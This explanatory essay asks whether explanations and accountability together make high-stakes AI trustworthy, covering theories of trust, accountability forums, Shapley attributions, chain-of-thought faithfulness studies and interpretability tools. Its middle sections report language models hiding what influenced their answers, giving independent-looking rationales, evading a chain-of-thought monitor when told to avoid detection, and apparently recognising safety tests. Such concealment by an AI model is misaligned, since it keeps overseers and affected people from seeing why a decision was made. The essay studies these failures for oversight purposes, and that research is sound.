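# Are Explanations and Accountability Together Enough to Make High-Stakes AI Trustworthy?

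## What does trusting an AI system require, and why pair explanations with accountability?

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people would be right to depend on. Trustworthiness matters most where mistakes can do serious harm and checking is hard. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans and sort emergency patients by urgency, biologists use them to predict how molecules behave, and public agencies use them to select benefit claims to pay or investigate. Nobody in these settings can independently check every output. Such uses can be called high-trust deployments, though the term has no settled technical meaning.

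Policymakers who want AI to be trustworthy in high-stakes settings tend to ask that the system give reasons people can understand, and that some person or institution be accountable for what it does. This seems sensible, since we ask much the same of doctors and civil servants. Whether explanations and accountability together are enough depends on what trust is, and on what each can do about a wrong decision.

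### Trust, reliance and deserving to be trusted

To rely on something is to act on it, whatever one thinks of it, and people rely on many things they do not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of a shopper who keeps buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. She no longer trusts the shop, but she has to eat, so she relies on it and perhaps on its new security guards. For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm you while not expecting them to. Kant's neighbours relied on his daily habits to set their clocks, and they would have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them.

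In her later lecture *Trust*, Baier placed competence alongside good will and stressed that trusting someone means giving them some discretion. That discretion has limits. In her 1986 paper, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps them, however kind his intentions.

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something for what matters, while being exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness is whatever makes that willingness deserved. One often exists without the other. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the example of the savers who trusted Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their money. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she said, and this requires judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

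In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that some scholars use "trustworthiness" to mean a real property of the system, while others use it to mean how the system appears to its users. Under the second definition, effective advertising would make a system more trustworthy without changing the system, which is a strong reason to prefer the first.

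Behaviour is a poor guide to trust as well. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) pointed out that people who tell pollsters they mistrust their water company still drink from the tap. This is some evidence of trust if they could buy bottled water instead, but poor evidence either way if they have no way to opt out. A patient whose hospital uses an algorithm to sort the queue can't opt out, and neither can nearly everyone who claims a state benefit. High usage in such places therefore shows only that people rely on the system.

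The most exact account of trust in AI comes from Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg. They hold that people always trust a system to do something in particular, and they borrow the word "contract" for that something. A contract might be "be correct on scans like these" or "do not discriminate by race". Their definitions go in order:

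- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model with that contract if she believes it trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, the question of trust does not arise.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness is what causes it.

The last definition comes with a test. Researchers can measure how much people trust the model, then handicap it or replace it with something that is always right, and measure their trust again. If doctors trust the handicapped model as much as they trusted the sound one, their trust depended on something else, such as a handsome interface. Warranted trust should be visible as calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

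Jacovi and Miller also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. A person may understand how the model actually reasons and find that this matches her idea of good reasoning, as when she trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or she may rely on results, as when she trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. In the second case, she is trusting whoever tested the model, and trusting that the test cases resemble her own. Explanations mostly support the first kind of trust, and only for people who already know what sound reasoning in the field looks like. A layperson gains nothing from reading even a tiny, perfectly legible model for an expert task. This is a problem for public administration, where the person affected by a decision is usually a layperson. *Trust in AI* (2022) takes the more radical view that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting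 a model.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

If trust depends on good will, it seems that people can trust software only if it is an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the best-known statement of this view, from the philosopher Karen Jones in 1996: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Jones thought that firms and government bodies have wills, so on her view people can trust a hospital or a ministry. Because she included artificial agents, her view also allows for trust in some machines, though it is harder to distinguish a machine from an artificial agent now than it was in 1996.

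Many writers on medical ethics treat trust in an AI system as trust in people. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (Igoumenidis and Velonaki, 2026) lists among the field's standing concerns that trusting AI essentially means trusting those who designed it and those who use it in the organisation and the clinic. On this view, "trustworthy AI" means trustworthy developers, hospitals and doctors.

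Others think the good-will condition is wrong for artefacts. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp ground trustworthiness in obligations that arise from a thing's function. Roughly, a system whose function is to find tumours ought to find them, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it can do so. J. Adam Carter, replying to them, thinks they largely succeed but worries about how much their account depends on these obligations. Jacovi and Miller instead count as AI any automation that its user treats as having intentions, whether or not it has them. For other automation, they are content to speak of reliance rather than trust.

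The dispute over whether people can properly trust a machine matters less for policy than it may seem. A claimant whose payments stop because of a faulty score is exposed to harm, and she has grounds to ask whether the system deserved her dependence on it, whether or not philosophers would call that dependence trust. The dispute does matter for deciding who is accountable. A model cannot lose its licence or pay compensation, so even someone who thinks people can properly trust a machine has to find a person or an institution to hold to account for it. Igoumenidis and Velonaki say that nobody has adequately answered the question of who is responsible when harm occurs.

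### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" can mean little more than "decent and responsible". Much work on AI has since adopted Bovens's definition.

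Suppose a city stops a woman's housing benefit because software flagged her claim, and she appeals. The city's benefits office is the actor, and the appeal tribunal is the forum. The office has to explain why it stopped the money. The tribunal asks what produced the flag and whether any official looked at her file, judges that the office acted wrongly, and restores the payments. If any one of these parts is missing, the rest are worth much less. If the office only publishes a description of its software, that is transparency, which Bovens says falls short of accountability on its own, since there may be nobody with standing to question the office about it and no penalty for a bad answer.

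Accountability forums include courts, regulators, auditors, parliaments, professional bodies and patients, and the consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Colleagues can also be a forum. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and of the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. The clinicians constantly made themselves answerable to one another and to the hospital by showing colleagues that their work was proper and competent. Much of the day-to-day questioning of a diagnosis happens in these exchanges, though hardly any of this would appear in a law about AI.

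### What counts as an explanation

Writers on AI use "explanation" to mean several different things. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Examples include a points score that adds two for age over seventy and one for high blood pressure, and a small decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced afterwards, either with a separate method or by asking the model itself. It can be produced even if the model is too complicated for anyone to follow. A common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that counted most towards a prediction. A language model also gives a post-hoc explanation when it writes a paragraph defending its answer. Such an account can be clear and convincing and still fail to describe what produced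 the output, a problem researchers discuss as faithfulness. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read how it made the decision directly from the model.

Procter and colleagues distinguish formal accounts from situated ones, a distinction that engineers tend to miss. A formal account, such as a written report or a script, stays much the same whoever reads it. When a colleague asks "what are you doing?", the speaker gives a situated account, fitting the answer to the listener and trying again if the listener looks puzzled. Procter and colleagues judge formal accounts clearly the easiest for explanation methods to supply. A heat map laid over a mammogram, for example, cannot detect that the radiologist has misread it.

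Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It overlaps with accountability, but a system can have one without the other. A regulator can fine a company without any victim getting her own decision reversed. An appeals office can also reverse many decisions while nobody asks why the organization keeps making them. To contest a decision, a person has to know it was made, understand enough of the reason to dispute it, and reach someone with the power to change it in time to help her.

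### How the two came to travel together

The pairing comes from *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. They compared six existing sets of principles and found that most of the material fitted under four headings long familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which combined intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). The fifth principle was meant to make the others enforceable. Nobody can tell whether a system is doing good or harm without some understanding of it, and that understanding is of no use unless someone has to answer for what it reveals.

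Floridi also sat on the expert group that the European Commission appointed to write its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. The group kept explicability as one of its four ethical principles, but listed transparency and accountability separately among the seven practical requirements it drew from those principles. As Jacovi and Miller describe the requirements, transparency covers good documentation, technical explainability, explanations adapted to the user, and making clear that an AI system is not a human. Accountability covers auditability, reporting of negative impacts, open acknowledgement of trade-offs, and redress. The group still linked the two in its discussion of fairness, where it said that a person contesting a decision must be able to identify who is accountable for it, and that the process behind the decision should be explicable.

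The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "accountable and transparent" and, as a separate characteristic, "explainable and interpretable." NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others.

None of these three documents claims that explanations and accountability are enough. The European group listed five other requirements, including robustness, and NIST put working properly first. Organisations tend to make the stronger claim later, when they treat a readable explanation and a named responsible official as sufficient grounds to go ahead with a system. The claim is still worth testing, because it is much easier to provide an explanation and name an official than to produce evidence that a system works well on the people it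 will be used on.

Research on trust in AI has covered explanations much more than accountability. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, sorted 329 papers by theme and put 53 under trust and explainability, transparency or interpretability, but only five under trust and accountability. Such sorting is partly a matter of judgement, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, read 33 papers on AI in emergency medicine and found that transparency, accountability and trust came up often, but that the analysis was mostly superficial and included little about urgency. That omission is surprising, because an emergency doctor may have only a minute or two to read an AI system's explanation and decide whether to believe it.

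### The best case for the pair

The case for putting explanations and accountability together is a good one, and it starts from how badly each does alone.

Suppose a bank's lending model gives every rejected applicant a clear and true reason, but nobody at the bank has a duty to respond. An applicant may see that the model has confused her with a bankrupt cousin, but she can't make anyone correct the mistake. Now suppose a hospital is fully liable for what its diagnostic software does, but the software gives no reasons. If a patient dies, an inquiry can establish that the software rated the patient low risk and that the doctor accepted the rating. It will struggle to determine whether the doctor was careless, whether the developer was, or whether even a good system would occasionally make this kind of error. Punishment on that basis would be close to arbitrary and would teach people little.

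Explanations and accountability each make up for a weakness in the other. Explanations give the forum something to examine, and accountability gives somebody a motive to examine it and the power to act on what it shows. Accountability should also stop some errors from ever reaching a patient or a claimant, because a developer who expects a regulator to ask why the model weighs postcodes so heavily has a reason to find out beforehand.

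Explanations can also show users when to rely on a model, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about some kinds of cases and usually wrong about others, the user knows when to follow it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. A lending officer with that knowledge can make better decisions than the model could alone, and can defend them afterwards.

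Procter and colleagues think people overlook the need to defend a decision after acting on an AI system's advice. An online shop's explanation for recommending a book goes no further than the shopper, but a clinician who acts on a diagnostic system's suggestion of cancer will have to justify her decision to colleagues and her hospital, using the system's reasons in her own account. Her standing is at stake, which is the best available ground for expecting her to examine those reasons carefully before she repeats them.

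The main doubt about accountability comes from O'Neill's lectures. She complained that new accountability systems made British schools, hospitals and universities answer to regulators and funders more than to the public, and measured what was easy to measure. Hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. "Perverse incentives are real incentives," she said. Similarly, an official whose employer counts how many AI recommendations she has reviewed has an incentive to click through them. The case for pairing explanations with accountability therefore depends on the right forum asking about the right thing, and a law that merely names a responsible person does not guarantee either.

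### The claim as a chain

The argument becomes easier to test once it is set out as a sequence. For explanations and accountability to correct a wrong decision, the explanation must expose the error, a reviewer must notice what it exposes, and somebody must be able to overturn the decision. If any step fails, the error stands. The number of errors corrected is therefore a product:

errors corrected = wrong decisions × share exposed × share of those noticed × share of those overturned

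In a hypothetical case, an agency makes 10,000 decisions with the help of an AI system, and 500 of them are wrong. The explanations expose 300 of these errors (60%). The reviewer notices half of those, or 150, and can overturn 70% of what she notices, so she corrects 105 and leaves 395 in place. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but nearly four in five errors remain because an error is corrected only if all three steps succeed.

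The same arithmetic gives an idea of where improvement would pay, if each change left the other steps alone.

| Change to the invented example | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 395 |
| Explanations expose every error | 175 | 325 |
| Reviewer notices every exposed error | 210 | 290 |
| Every noticed error can be overturned | 150 | 350 |
| Reviewer notices everything and can overturn everything | 300 | 200 |

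Perfect explanations on their own would correct 175 errors and leave 325. Perfect noticing would do a little better, but only because the share for noticing, one half, was the lowest of the three. Different numbers would give a different ranking, but the product of several fractions is always smaller than any of them.

The example ignores correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If she reversed just over 1.1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she would introduce as many errors as the 105 she corrected. The example also counts all errors equally, although a missed tumour is far more serious than a late payment. Finally, it leaves out errors that come to light in other ways, such as through a blood test or a complaint, and errors that the developer prevented because she expected to be held accountable for them. These last two omissions may make explanations and accountability look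 less effective than they are.

The largest simplification is treating the steps as independent, because they may affect one another. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence. A doctor shows it when she prescribes what the software suggests despite contrary signs in the patient, or when she misses a problem because no alert went off. A fluent explanation might make this worse by making her feel that the checking is already done. Suppose the agency buys perfect explanations and its reviewer, reassured, now notices 30% of the errors they expose instead of half. She corrects 500 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 105 decisions, the same number as before the purchase. Accountability can also make the reviewer more attentive. If she knows that a tribunal will question her and begins to notice 80% of the errors that the old, imperfect explanations expose,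 she corrects 168, almost as many as she would have corrected with perfect explanations and her old habits.

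## Are the reasons an AI system gives the ones that produced its answer?

An explanation can expose an error only if it describes what went wrong. Suppose a hospital's software rates a patient as low risk because her scan came from a scanner used mostly for healthy outpatients, but explains the rating by citing her clear lungs. A careful doctor checks the scan, sees that the lungs are clear, and accepts the rating without learning that it was based on the scanner and that the lungs played no part in it.

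### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, while a plausible one is convincing to people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two, and suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. A judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may give legal weight to reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

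Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the explanations look less sensible when the model is wrong, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the output.

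The remaining option is to change what the stated reason cites, run the model again, and see whether the output changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, to explain a computer script containing a function that picks a random number. The model usually got the function's range wrong, giving 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. One possible reason was that the function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error fell from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. This result would count against anyone who blamed the script's length instead, since the length hadn't changed.

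Researchers use erasure to test explanations that highlight parts of a text. If the explanation is right, deleting the words marked as most important should change the output, and deleting the least important should leave it the same. A cruder check is to scramble the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods produce the same explanations after the scrambling. Such methods can't be explaining anything about the model. In general, a check on an explanation must be able to show that it is wrong.

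These experiments show that a factor mattered, but not how the model used it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations in their collection are probably incomplete or partly wrong, even where the experiments behind them are sound. Different tests of faithfulness also rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating these tests an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that people call interpretable by design. Researchers once treated attention, a component that gives some words more weight than others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

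Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness will probably never be found, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That seems right, and it means "is this system explainable?" is too vague a question for a hospital or ministry to ask a supplier.

### Feature attribution

Many risk scores come with a list of the features that pushed the score up or down. A common way to produce the list borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a feature's Shapley value as its average marginal contribution across all possible coalitions of features. In symbols, for feature i among n features:

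φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

In an invented example, a fraud score depends on two features: the claimant recently moved house (A), and her income is irregular (B). The baseline score is 10. A alone raises it to 30, B alone to 20, and both together to 60. The two features can be added in only two orders.

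| Order in which the features come in | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 and B gets 20, which add up to the full rise from 10 to 60. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it is easy to overinterpret.

If the claimant had not moved house, her score would have been 40 points lower, 20 instead of 60, though she would naturally read "moved house: 30" as meaning 30 points lower. The figures differ because moving and irregular income reinforce each other, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect equally between them. A second model that simply adds 30 points for moving and 20 for irregular income would produce an identical explanation for this claimant, so she couldn't tell from it which model had scored her. If the office investigates every score above 25, staying put would have spared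 her an investigation under the first model, where she would have scored 20, but not under the second, where she would have scored 30.

The numbers also describe the model's arithmetic, not what causes fraud. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) distinguishes explaining the prediction algorithm from taking account of how the features affect one another in the world. Suppose that moving house always makes a person's income irregular for a while. Then moving alone raises the score to 60, because the irregular income follows. Redoing the calculation with 60 in place of 30 gives A 45 points and B only 5. The model and the claimant are the same, but the points differ because the calculation now includes the effect of moving on income.

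Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values adds further complexity, including the need for causal reasoning. They also doubt that Shapley values suit what people want from explanations. A list of attributions is still a sensible place to start for a developer who wants to know whether a model uses postcodes at all, but a claimant deciding what to dispute would find it more useful to have her case rerun with one fact changed.

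### Chain of thought

Large language models can produce a chain of thought, step-by-step text written before the answer, that looks much more like a reason. Models often answer better when they write one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique. They estimate that 21.7% make a central claim that depends on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35 (40%), though that sample is small.

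Barez and colleagues set several conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Replacing a step with its opposite must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps and not on something else, and the chain must include every critical cause. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though less strictly, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. The chain doesn't have to record every internal calculation.

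Researchers typically test this by adding something to a prompt that could influence the model's answer, then checking whether its chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by reordering the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often picked whichever option was in that position. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models never mentioned the ordering in their chains of thought but wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

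Those models are long out of date, and newer "reasoning models" are trained specifically to produce long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer chain is not a sign of a more faithful one.

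In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered each question without help, then again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the case as influenced, and another language model judged whether the first model's chain of thought had openly relied on the hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more likely to acknowledge it.

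The apparent improvement since 2025 rests on a weak comparison. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure for the same model. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge also made a large difference. Young's second procedure searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

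| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

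Models hid an expert's influence nearly half the time according to one judging procedure and almost never according to the other. A model's chain of thought can mention the expert in passing and still present the conclusion as independent, and the two procedures seem to treat such cases differently. A single "faithfulness rate" on a supplier's data sheet would therefore mean little unless the sheet also specified the hints and the judging procedure used.

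Young's most worrying result for hospitals and benefit offices is that models often leave the hint out of their final answers, which staff and patients usually read instead of the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Short answers may also leave most things out, but readers don't learn about the hint in either case.

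The newest replication is more encouraging about some tasks. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on an idea that Emmons and colleagues had tried only on Google's Gemini models. Simple hints gave the wrong answer outright. A model can use such a hint without working anything out, so its chain of thought may play no part in producing its answer. Complex hints gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer. If the calculation is too hard to do without writing out steps, a model that uses the hint has to include those steps in its chain of thought.

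Every model followed simple hints more often than chance, and the models left much of this unmentioned. The rate of following hints without mentioning them, minus the rate at which the model would have chosen that answer anyway, ranged from 3 percentage points for the most transparent models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this difference fell close to zero for most models, but it was 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B on a slightly different version of the test. The experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to solve a hint or solved it and didn't use it.

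How much a model needs to write down also depends on the model. Most models needed written steps to solve hints based on multiplying large numbers, but writing steps improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. A stronger model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often showed their working even when they didn't have to, which is good news for now, but they warn that models trained differently could stop doing this.

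Unfaithful chains also turn up without planted hints, though Barez and colleagues accept that tests using such hints may overstate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found them on standard test questions. A model might, for example, miscalculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed its written steps would get a different answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared chains from cases where the same model gave opposite answers to a question. They were 96% as similar as chains that led to the same answer, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed. Similarity of wording is an imprecise measure, since one "not" can reverse an argument, but a reviewer skimming those chains would find little to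 explain why the answers differed.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses its models' chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. It calls a model monitorable if an observer can infer what the model is doing from what it writes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with OpenAI's new flagship model, reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

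In these tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about its conduct, such as whether a planted hint affected the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the conduct when it occurred with how often it correctly finds that it didn't. Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. When both models wrote long chains, the gap mostly closed.

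On a set of health queries labelled "Patient Opinion", testers' changes to the queries shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale. Astra's final answers to these queries disclosed the influence more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found. A hospital that read only the final answers would therefore have seen an improvement, while a safety team reading the chains saw a decline.

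OpenAI also reported that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol, and released it partly for that reason. When OpenAI told the model to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded, so a model's explanations can be manipulated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Reasoning may keep getting harder to follow because of how models are designed. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before producing any text. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

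### Reading a model's internal representations

Because the written reasons may be wrong, researchers can look at the calculation itself. A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and updates. Researchers who study these internal representations try to find out which concepts the numbers stand for.

Examining a model's internal computation can reveal that its explanation is false. Barez and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a remembered table of rough sums with a separate calculation. But when asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a prompt hinted that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The written derivation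 seemed to reach 4 independently, but the internal analysis showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a more general tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate how a small change in the activations there would alter the final layer:

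J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

h stands for the activations, t for a position in the text, and t′ for the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts separates what an activation generally leads the model to say from its effect in one sentence. The researchers get the list by multiplying the activations by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's own last step for choosing words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. It has also shown words for a bug in code the model was reading, and for the function of a protein given only as a raw sequence.

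The words the lens shows could also be merely a plausible explanation, so the researchers test them by swapping two concepts inside the model and leaving the rest of the activation alone. Suppose a model is internally working out which country a city belongs to, and the lens shows "Paris". If the lens has found a working part of the reasoning, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should change the answer from France to Italy. When the researchers instead suppressed the representations the lens finds, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test, and deleting those representations could cause harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent.

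This is better evidence than any chain of thought, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw an effect. It is still incomplete, because the lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it misses most of what the model represents. A forbidden factor could therefore influence the answer without the lens showing it.

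Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about reading a model's activations without intervening. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had helped uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but that success did not carry over to ordinary behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated only 0.6% of the real causal links. The Jacobian lens was not among the three tools, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done.

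### What an imperfectly faithful explanation is good for

Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being strictly faithful, and for some purposes they are right. OpenAI's monitors did much better with access to the chain of thought than with only actions and final outputs. A safety team scanning millions of conversations wants leads to investigate and can tolerate missing some. Barez and colleagues also recommend keeping chains of thought for monitoring and communication. They regard a chain that leaves out a mental shortcut as incomplete rather than false, and so still useful after validation.

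A chain can also contain claims that a reader can check. If a model recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor can check the kidney tests and the prescribing guidelines, as she might after a colleague's suggestion. If both support the lower dose, the recommendation is good, and it hardly matters whether the chain shows how the model reached it.

Whether the stated reasons produced the answer matters a great deal when the question is about the decision process, such as whether a model used a claimant's ethnicity, why it flagged her, or whether its developer should have foreseen the error. For these questions, a model's admission that it used a factor is much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose a forbidden factor influences 200 of 1,000 decisions, and the model's chain of thought never reports an influence that wasn't there. If the model discloses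 the factor 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, 50 chains mention it and 950 don't, but the factor influenced 150 of those 950 decisions. A silent chain therefore lowers the chance that the factor played a role only from 20% to about 16%. At Young's average disclosure rate of 69.7%, the chance falls to about 7%, which is still too high to rule out the factor in any particular case.

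An agency that wants to know whether ethnicity or an address changed a decision can change that one fact and run the case again, several times if the output varies. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs roughly one or two dollars. The agency has to keep the version of the model that made the decision and all the input it received, and someone has to think of the right fact to change.

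## Can a system be built so that every step of its reasoning can be checked?

An agency that reruns a case with one fact changed is testing a model it can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that agencies shouldn't use such models for serious decisions. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She wants courts and hospitals to use interpretable models instead, which people can check line by line.

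### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Explanations of black boxes usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong in hers.

Even a model that imitates another's predictions almost perfectly can give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data Rudin has worked with, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions,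 of depending on race. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it to check.

COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
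- a person of any age with more than three prior offences

On the county's data, the two models make both kinds of error at similar rates. CORELS finds its rules by minimising a sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

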